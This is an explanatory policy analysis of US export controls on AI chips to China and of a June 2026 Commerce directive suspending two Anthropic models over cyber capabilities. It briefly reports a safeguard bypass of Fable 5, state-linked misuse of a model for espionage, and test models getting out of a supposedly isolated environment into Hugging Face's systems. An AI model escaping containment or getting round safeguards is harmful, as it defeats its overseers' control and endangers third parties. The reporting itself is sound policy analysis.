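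ByteDance and Tencent received the first known deliveries in August, after Beijing had set up its own approval procedure. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of what each company could buy under its American licenses had to stay outside the mainland. Those licenses did not allow a Chinese company to install the chips in Malaysia instead, because BIS still had a presumption of denial for licenses to Chinese companies abroad. The remaining option was Hong Kong, which US export law treats as part of China, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong cannot supply the power to run the chips.

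By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. In July, Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they might approve fewer than 200,000 in total.

Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, told analysts on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25 and had no plans to ship more. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace",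 as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

These figures are hard to reconcile. At $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or had sold some of them earlier, or the estimate of the stockpile is too high. The sales figure is more reliable because Nvidia has a legal duty to report it accurately. That figure suggests that the government collected at most about $600 million from that quarter's sales.

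A much larger trade may be taking place without these licenses. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. The card is a weaker product that complies with the export limits, so the case-by-case review, the volume cap and the 25 percent would not apply to the order. If each card had the same TPP as an H20, the order would come to about 450,000 H100-equivalents, half as much as all the chips BIS approved.

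### Whether sales would hold back Huawei

The argument for selling AI chips to China is the usual one for promoting exports, applied to a rival. Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write their programs for Nvidia's software, which makes it hard to switch to Huawei. Sales to China therefore take customers from Huawei, along with money it could use to improve its chips, and give Nvidia more revenue for research. Kessler made the general point in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, where he said that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Huang had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would hurt the United States.

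This argument has some merit as a criticism of the original 2022 policy. Developers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips have to learn to use other chips, and the embargo gave Huawei a protected market. But the argument assumes that Chinese companies decide which chips to buy, and in 2026 they did not. Beijing let them have limited numbers of H200s for training models and wanted them to use Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Under this arrangement, Nvidia's chips do the work for which Huawei's are not yet good enough, so American sales help Chinese AI developers without taking many customers from Huawei.

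The opposing argument is that Chinese developers lack computing power more than anything else, as DeepSeek's founder had said of his own company. Prices support this. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times as much as a year earlier. Companies would not pay that much if Chinese-made chips were an adequate replacement.

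Beijing probably refused to let in most of the chips because it wanted to end China's dependence on the United States, even if that slowed Chinese companies down for a few years. The companies still needed chips immediately, so the refusal probably does not show that computing power was less scarce than it had seemed. If this explanation is right, Americans who favored sales were wrong to expect China to accept dependence, and those who opposed them were wrong to expect it to take every chip it could get.

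### How much the sales could add to Chinese computing power

The H200s can be roughly compared with what Huawei could make. CSIS projected 1.8 million Huawei chips for 2025. These would equal about 1.42 million H100s if all were 910Cs, or about 730,000 if all were 910Bs at the higher of the two speeds CSIS gives. The true figure is somewhere between the two.

| Quantity of H200s | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's projected 2025 output |
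|---|---|---|
| Requested by exporters | 3,400,000 | 240 to 467 percent |
| Approved by BIS | 879,868 | 62 to 121 percent |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 42 to 82 percent |
| Upper limit Beijing reportedly considered | 200,000 | 14 to 27 percent |
| Obtained by one large internet company | 10,000 | about 1 percent |

The estimate treats every approved chip as an H200, although some were MI325Xs, which have about a third more TPP. It assumes that each licensed chip adds to China's supply rather than replacing one that would have been smuggled in. It also uses Huawei's projected output for 2025 as the basis for comparison, so the shares would be lower if Huawei made more chips in 2026. TPP does not measure memory or software, where Nvidia has an advantage, so an H200 is more useful for training a model than its TPP suggests.

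Within these limits, the approvals were large. If China had accepted all the chips, it would have gained roughly as much computing power as its leading chipmaker could add in a year. It would still have been far behind the United States, where American companies were expected to install 16 times as many AI chips in 2025 alone as BIS approved for China. The actual deliveries had little effect, mainly because of Chinese policy.

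### Congress and chip sales to China

Members of Congress from both parties tried to limit the sales before they began. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version of the annual defense bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final bill in early December, around the time Trump announced the H200 decision. The supply assurances in BIS's January rule also put American customers first, but BIS can change that rule at any time.

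The AI OVERWATCH Act, as Mast introduced it in December 2025, would have gone further by letting Congress review and block licenses for chip sales to China, much as it can with arms sales. Republican senator Jim Banks got his version into the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that China had attacked this and two other export control measures in the bill as a threat to global supply chains.

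On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed to attach three export control bills to the final defense package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI OVERWATCH Act as the most important of the three. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The measure has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

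The ban would not end H200 sales. BIS's limits already exclude Blackwells from case-by-case review, so in the short term the act would mostly turn an existing policy into law. In practice, it would constrain the president, who said in August 2025 that he might allow a weakened Blackwell and who could otherwise use such a chip in trade talks. Former congressman Todd Tiahrt opposed adding chip controls to the defense bill, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that lawmakers could protect American technology without harming the chip industry.

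### The January 2025 reasons and a license with a price

Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company still requires a license from BIS, as it did in January 2025. The license now limits sales to China relative to sales in the United States, and in practice it also requires a payment to the U.S. government. The reasons officials gave in January 2025 can explain some of these requirements.

The new rule most clearly addresses the danger of military use. It bars military users, requires buyers to screen their customers and restricts the transfer of weights. But in January 2025 the same concern had led BIS to presume that it would deny a license for even a single H100. The new policy is consistent with that concern only if buyers screen their customers effectively. BIS did not explain why it had become more confident that they would, and its means of checking had hardly improved.

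The concern about surveillance has almost disappeared. The 2025 rule banned using chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance, but the conditions for China include no such ban. Some Chinese surveillance companies cannot use the chips because they are on BIS's Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organizations, but a city police department that is not on the list could rent them.

The approvals are incompatible with the hope that a slower spread of advanced AI would leave time for safety measures. BIS approved about three times as many chips for Tencent as the 2025 rule's country allocation would have allowed for all of India through 2027. The license conditions include no requirements for testing models or reporting accidents, so they do nothing to offset the approvals for people whose main fear is that an AI system will behave in unintended ways.

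The goal of American leadership fits the licensing policy better, but in a weaker form. In January 2025, officials wanted to preserve and extend the lead, while this policy aims only to stay ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that its conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The volume cap follows from that aim, since for each chip model it limits China to one unit for every two sold in America. Because Blackwells are excluded, the real ratio favors the United States by more than two to one.

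None of the reasons given in January explains the 25 percent duty. Nvidia's paying it does not make a chip less dangerous in the hands of the Chinese army. The duty also differs from the taxes economists recommend on activities that harm others. Such a tax could in principle reduce sales until the benefits outweighed the risks, but it would be higher for riskier buyers, and this duty is the same for all of them. It would also have deterred few customers, because H200 servers were selling in China for three times the previous year's price.

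The duty also gives the government a reason to approve sales. At $25,000 a chip, the 879,868 approved chips would have brought in about $5.5 billion in duties. BIS is supposed to refuse dangerous exports, but the government loses revenue whenever it does. BIS does not keep the money, and nothing in the published data shows that the revenue influenced a particular license.

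## June 2026: a license requirement for two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to them. The department had stopped enforcing the control on model weights thirteen months earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organizations could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters to block dangerous cybersecurity requests.

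### The letter and the shutdown

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the order in a private letter. The order covered transfers of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026), so it applied to a Canadian in Boston on a work visa and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

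Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

The department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware, White House adviser David Sacks said the administration acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow bypass that had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some of its own older and weaker ones, and found that all eight could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report.

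Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but others did too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. *The Anthropic episode*, by the law professor Théodore Christakis, cites New York Times reporting that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading.

The Amazon report also doesn't explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, since the bypass concerned safeguards on the public model. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a possible explanation: a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government never raised the matter.

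### How access returned

On June 26 Lutnick exempted approved organizations, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline. The list of approved organizations had more than 100 entries, all American, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

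Four days later he lifted the requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

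Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Although the legal requirement had ended, Mythos 5 was still available only to American organizations, and Anthropic was still in talks with the government and waiting for its agreement on when foreign partners could have the model.

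### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export law traditionally deals with things that move from one holder to another. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on a server and only text crosses the border. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the department was controlling the weights, some of the model's answers, or all use of the model.

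The model weights fit the law best, but a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign staff and hardly any customers. Some of the models' answers might also qualify as "technology", which the export regulations define as information needed to develop or use certain items, including tools for cyberattacks. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on every use makes sense only if Anthropic's filters cannot block those answers reliably.

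The claim to control all use is the weakest. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export, and that those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The bill would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

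Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other lets BIS notify a company that it needs a license because of a risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about those countries to cover every foreign person.

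In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria, and whether he had skipped the public notice that the law requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order.

### The directive and ECCN 4E091

| | ECCN 4E091, January 2025 | Directive of June 12, 2026 |
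|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | All | Anthropic |
| Basis for control | At least 10²⁶ training operations | Officials' concern about two models' cyber capabilities |
| What needed a license | Transferring unpublished weights | Any access by a foreign person |
| Notice | 120 days | None |
| Partner countries | Exception for companies based there | No exception |
| Developer's foreign employees | Exempt if permanent | Covered, with an exemption for Mythos 5 from June 26 |

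The directive's one clear advantage was that officials could respond to what a model could do, regardless of how many operations its training took. ECCN 4E091 would have missed a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

The 2025 rule took more account of whether a control would achieve anything, since its threshold was meant to rise with the best published model. Hoefer calls this an incremental-risk approach. The alternative is to control a model because it has a sensitive capability, whether or not other models have it too. Anthropic argued in June that other models could do the same things, which would have been a strong reason not to control Fable 5 under the incremental-risk approach but was irrelevant under the alternative. Lutnick never said which approach he was taking.

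The difference in notice is smaller than it looks, because a standing rule needs its transition period only once. If BIS had kept ECCN 4E091, it would have applied to any new model above the threshold from the day the developer finished it. A 120-day delay in the June requirement would have postponed it to October 10, far too late for an urgent security flaw.

It would not have kept foreigners from using Fable 5, however, because it did not restrict use through an API. A spy who can use a model that way does not need its weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used one of the company's models, without stealing it, to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The campaign is a reason to extend controls to access, although a restriction on foreigners is hard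 to enforce when people can open accounts under false names.

### Allies without an exemption

In January 2025 France was in the first tier, while Polish officials complained about their country's rank. In June 2026 the department treated the two countries alike. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the European Union had just obtained an offer of access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later.

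The G7 countries met in France that week. President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, but said it was good that American officials recognized the dangers of such models, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI*. He warned that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or their companies access, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (2026).

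Christakis disagrees with the several French politicians who called the order a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. The administration had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. When Anthropic refused, officials had no law that clearly let them order a domestic shutdown at once. The president's emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly about directing production. Export law was available immediately, and it distinguishes between Americans and foreigners. Christakis concludes that the order's wording came from the law officials used, not from a wish to cut off allies.

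This is convincing about the motive for the first letter, but less so about June 26, when the government restored access to Mythos only for American organizations. Losing a tool it relies on also harms a hospital, even if nobody intended the harm.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, therefore focus on Washington's power to withdraw access to the best models, which they argue it can now do within days. They also argue that this access is becoming part of a country's cyber defense. They compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though much of Europe was allied with Washington.

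The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) points out that running American services in French data centers would not stop the American government from having them switched off. The order applied to Anthropic itself, so customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms also lost access.

### Open-weight models as a hedge

If a country has a model's weights on its own computers, no outsider can switch the model off. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running open-weight models for a government's most sensitive work would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas training a leading model would cost billions.

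The hedge improved in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. British and American government evaluators tested its cyber capabilities in a 32-stage exercise on a simulated company network. It reached stage 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the exercise once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. The evaluators had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got worse results from them. Even so, a defender with only Kimi K3 would have been well behind an attacker with a leading closed model.

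Open models carry other risks. Users can remove the safeguards, and China could stop its companies from publishing future models. In July there were also reports that the United States was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights, and the computers to run them, instead of relying on a website to keep offering the download.

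Those computers would mostly contain American chips. Promoting chip exports therefore helps other countries protect themselves against losing American models, since a data center full of Nvidia chips can run Kimi K3. Washington has less leverage over chips that have already been sold than over a service it can have shut down the same evening, which gives buyers a reason to buy the chips and avoid the service.

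### Speed and a blunter tool

Hoefer gives the best argument for the department's action. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may act too late. New models also appear faster than agencies can write regulations. The department can at least withdraw a letter quickly. Lutnick lifted the June requirement after 18 days, whereas BIS took 18 months to formally remove the 2025 rule.

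Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, however, warned that without broader rules on AI safety, the department might have only private, one-off orders to rely on. It contrasted the June letter with the department's complaint a year earlier that the 2025 rule was burdensome. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and might well have preferred a published rule, even a burdensome one.

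Dropping ECCN 4E091 only partly explains why the June requirement was so blunt, because that control did not cover access. The 2025 rule did distinguish partners from other countries and a company's employees from its customers, and those distinctions would have been useful in June. Lutnick could have put similar exceptions in his first letter. Mythos 5 had only a small number of approved users, and exempting them on June 12 would have been no harder than approving more than 100 organizations two weeks later. Fable 5 was harder, because any exception based on nationality would have required Anthropic to check millions of users.

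Case-by-case decisions can still be public and planned. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). The Commerce Department already had a center that tested models before release, but it had no published standard for which results would lead to which restrictions. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could provide one through a temporary category on the control list. The need for speed justifies a power to act by letter, but other developers should still be able to know what would lead to one.

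### Misuse controls for models, promotion for chips

BIS had barely mentioned the fear of misuse when it withdrew the 2025 rule, but that fear was now the official reason for a stricter control than the Biden administration had ever placed on a model. This is stronger evidence that the fear of misuse motivates controls than the January 2025 preamble is, because the Trump administration had strong political reasons to avoid its predecessor's arguments.

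Officials may have had other motives for acting against Anthropic, which weakens this evidence. The company was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein also reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. But in the same month, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which suggests the concern about cyber capabilities went beyond one company.

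BIS treated chips differently. By the end of May, it had approved the sale of almost 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, relying on assurances that military intelligence services would not use them. In June the department cited the same kind of user as its reason to keep Canadians from using Fable 5 in the United States. A former official quoted by Christakis called the combination "absurd". One defense is that a finished model gives a spy agency a capability immediately, while chips must first be used to train or run a model. But this defense is weak for chips as powerful as the H200, which can do both.

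The two policies also conflicted. From April to June, the Commerce Department invited American companies to propose packages of chips, models and applications for foreign governments. For the last 18 days of that period, foreigners could not use two of the best American models. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned that countries might respond by turning to Chinese AI, which export promotion is meant to prevent.

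The terms of Fable 5's return closely fit the misuse framing. Anthropic had to deal with security risks and report malicious activity, and it offered government evaluators earlier access to new models. The evaluators' tests could also reveal unintended behavior, but the announced terms did not require Anthropic to look for it or report it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing in an environment it believed was isolated had got into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the models' safeguards without properly isolating the models. A license requirement for foreign users would not have prevented this, because it happened during an American company's own tests.

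## May 2025 to November 2026: how the rule was replaced

In May 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the 2025 rule and promised to remove it from the Code of Federal Regulations. An agency can do that only by publishing another regulation that deletes or rewrites the first, and BIS took 18 months to publish one. The country allocations, the low-volume exception and the control on model weights therefore stayed in the Code until November 19, 2026.

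The Commerce Department made one earlier attempt, sending a draft replacement to the White House in February 2026. The White House reviews important regulations before publication and collects other agencies' objections. By mid-May, BIS had published nothing from the draft. The administration could manage without a general rule for a while because it was negotiating chip deals with the Gulf states one by one and had already written a separate policy for selling H200s to China.

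Ignoring the old text carried some risk for companies, because the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out. A shipment of H100s to India in June 2025 would have been open to prosecution until June 2030, under a different president. Buyers had reason to worry too, because on a strict reading General Prohibition 10, the provision BIS had used to warn companies against Huawei's chips, also applied to an Indian data center that held unlicensed H100s. A company accused of a violation could have argued that it had relied on BIS's own announcement. BIS says it never enforced the rule against anyone.

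### Whether a press release can be a rule

On November 19, 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required BIS to send it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it could take effect, and Congress could then cancel it by joint resolution. BIS had not sent the announcement to Congress or GAO.

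GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued on May 12, concluded that the announcement's order to stop enforcing the 2025 rule met the legal definition of a rule, because it applied to every company and to all future shipments. The announcement also promised to rescind the 2025 rule, but that was only a plan, and GAO accepted the department's view that there was nothing to review until the formal process began.

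The act exempts rules about an agency's internal procedures unless they substantially affect outsiders. According to Pillsbury, GAO found that the exemption did not apply, because the order had suspended licensing and reporting requirements that companies would otherwise have faced. GAO also cited Commerce's own statement that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace ...", which is hard to reconcile with a purely internal instruction.

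GAO objected to an agency suspending a whole regulation for everyone without going through the steps for repealing it. It did not question agencies' everyday decisions not to pursue particular cases. In Pillsbury's reading, the 2025 rule was still legally in effect after the decision, and no valid act had exempted anyone from complying.

GAO cannot force an agency to act, however, and BIS went on as before. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on May 18. By Senate practice, this step can start the period in which senators may seek a vote on a resolution to cancel a rule that the agency never submitted. Such a resolution would have needed President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. It would also have been odd to vote for, because canceling the order not to enforce would have brought back the whole 2025 rule, including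 its limits on Poland and India.

### The Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia

The unrepealed text caused a more practical problem because of how BIS had drafted the 2025 rule. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country had needed a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world. For the most powerful chips, the 2025 rule moved that requirement from its own paragraph into the one containing the new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the new requirements, which left it unclear whether it would still enforce the older one in the same paragraph.

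On the most literal reading, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a license for weaker chips, because the rule for those chips had stayed in place, but not for H100s or Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, rejected that reading. The requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies predated the 2025 rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule had never covered it, and exporters should "continue to seek BIS licenses". BIS added that, "until further notice", genuine data center operators otherwise following the rules did not have to stop using chips they already had.

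The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) described the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the withdrawal had created. Trump officials disputed that there had been a gap, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Their position was reasonable, because BIS's January 2026 rule on H200 sales had kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies abroad, which would have been pointless if those companies needed no license. But BIS also wrote that it had been getting questions about the point, so some exporters were unsure, and its assurance about chips already in use would have had little purpose if no such chips had been delivered. Tech Times puts the possible gap at 18 months, but it can hardly have been longer than about a year, since the doubt began with the announcement of May 13, 2025.

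The guidance dealt only with chips that Chinese companies bought. They could still rent them.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, made renting a political issue. It supplied Chinese companies with computing power from Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia. It is also suspected of sending some of its chips to China, which would have been a crime.

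The Commerce and Justice Departments' chronology of the Megaspeed investigation appears in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman who had led it. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore's government has confirmed its own investigation into possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia and perhaps further.

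Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. That is about 30 times the value of the servers in the Singapore fraud case that Anthropic cited in 2025.

In the second week of November 2026, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to her. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late in restricting Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump acknowledged the tension between the two departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

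The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the new rule on November 16, the Monday after the resignation, and said in its press release that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS's own staff normally write export rules. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS may have meant to give the other two bodies credit for the rule or to disclaim credit itself.

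Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably explains the rule's timing better than its contents, since BIS had asked cloud companies in 2023 what to do about Chinese customers who rent chips abroad, and lawyers who follow the subject had long expected a rule on it.

The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence". A footnote attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, and explains that the new term simply replaces the old one. "Advanced SI semiconductors" are the same chips as before, and the rule has no special provisions for AI that surpasses human abilities.

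### A license to serve Chinese customers

Regulating rented computing power raised a legal difficulty for BIS, much like the one raised by its June order to Anthropic. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had said in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that the export regulations did not cover rented computing power or the remote use of software. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that many people saw this as a gap in the agency's authority. The Senate had not passed the House's bill to close that gap when BIS acted.

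The November rule avoids this difficulty by regulating the chip rather than the rental. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country now needs a license if they know it will go into a data center that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. Export law counts a change in how an item is used as a transfer, even if the item never moves. So a data center that bought its chips to serve Malaysian banks needs a license when it starts renting them to a Chinese company, even if its present owner had nothing to do with the original sale.

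"Knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot protect itself by not asking. The rule requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. It also covers computing power supplied indirectly, so the requirement still applies to a data center that rents chips to a Singaporean middleman who lets companies in Shenzhen use them.

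Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control sets no minimum for American content. Many export controls exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, but this one covers a server built in Thailand if it contains a controlled chip, however small the American share.

BIS will review applications case by case. This makes renting easier than buying, because a Chinese company that wants to own chips in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. The difference makes sense if the aim is to keep some leverage, since a data center can cut off a tenant whose license lapses, but a seller cannot easily get a chip back.

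The requirement appears to apply only outside the United States. BIS describes it as a control on overseas data centers, and a chip that stays in Virginia is never exported. A Chinese company can apparently still rent any number of chips in the United States, unless another rule bars that customer or its purpose.

### What counts as a significant volume

The threshold is 12 million TPP:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

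This is a small cluster, which would draw about one megawatt by the rule of thumb that 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts. It takes fewer of Nvidia's newer chips to reach the threshold, about 333 B200s or 200 GB300s.

It is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP, or 1,699 H100s, that the 2025 rule would have let a company in the second tier buy every year without a license. The older limit counted purchases by buyers BIS did not distrust, while the new one counts what Chinese companies can use, so the two are not directly comparable. But they give a rough idea of how much computing power BIS thought harmless in each case. A rented cluster like DeepSeek's, with just over 2,000 chips that did arithmetic as fast as H100s, would have more than two and a half times the computing power the new limit allows.

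At their theoretical peak for 8-bit numbers, 758 H100s would need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold of the 2025 rule's control on model weights, and about 11 weeks to perform 10²⁵. In practice, both would take a good deal longer. So the limit rules out the largest training runs and makes fairly large ones slow. It leaves much more room for running finished models, which takes far fewer chips.

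Yet the November rule covers running models as well as training them, and in that respect it is stricter than the Biden administration's. Under the 2025 rule, ByteDance could have rented any number of chips from a validated data center in Malaysia for any purpose except training the largest closed models. The data center now needs a license for almost any purpose once it passes 758 H100-equivalents. The 628 megawatts that ByteDance was to lease in Malaysia could have powered more than 600 times that number.

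The exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products a shopper sees or which video comes next. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that these do not pose the same threat. The exception could be very valuable to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. It is a little inconsistent with the same document's list of dangers, which includes "weaponized disinformation", because a program that decides what hundreds of millions of people watch would be a good way to spread it. The exception will also be hard to enforce, because chips used to rank videos can be switched to training a language model the same day, and the data center's owner has to know which they are doing.

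### Linked data centers

If the limit applied to each data center separately, operators could avoid it by splitting a customer's chips across several buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", meaning facilities that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company that rents 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore exceeds the limit only if the two sites work as one system.

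This definition suits training fairly well, because training one model at two sites requires them to exchange data constantly, which makes them linked. Running a finished model doesn't require such a link, since each site can hold its own copy and serve its own users. An operator with ten data centers might give a Chinese customer 750 H100s in each, 7,500 in all, without a license if it kept the sites unlinked.

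The definition is inconvenient for ordinary cloud companies, since sharing work among sites is most of what they sell. Morrison Foerster advises them to check whether BIS might add their sites together, and to consider serving Chinese customers from separate equipment. It also suggests that they comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together. BIS will take public comments until January 19, 2027.

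### Ninety days for existing customers

Many data centers were already over the limit when the rule came out. To keep these customers, they must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, which is by February 17, 2027. Even an operator that applies promptly could miss the deadline if BIS takes too long to decide.

An operator that carries on without one will "face future export restrictions". Breaking an export rule usually leads to a fine or prosecution, but here BIS threatens to withhold the next shipment of chips. The reason may be that the operator has done nothing that could require a license. If it imported its chips lawfully and has used them for the same customers ever since, there has been no new export and no change of use.

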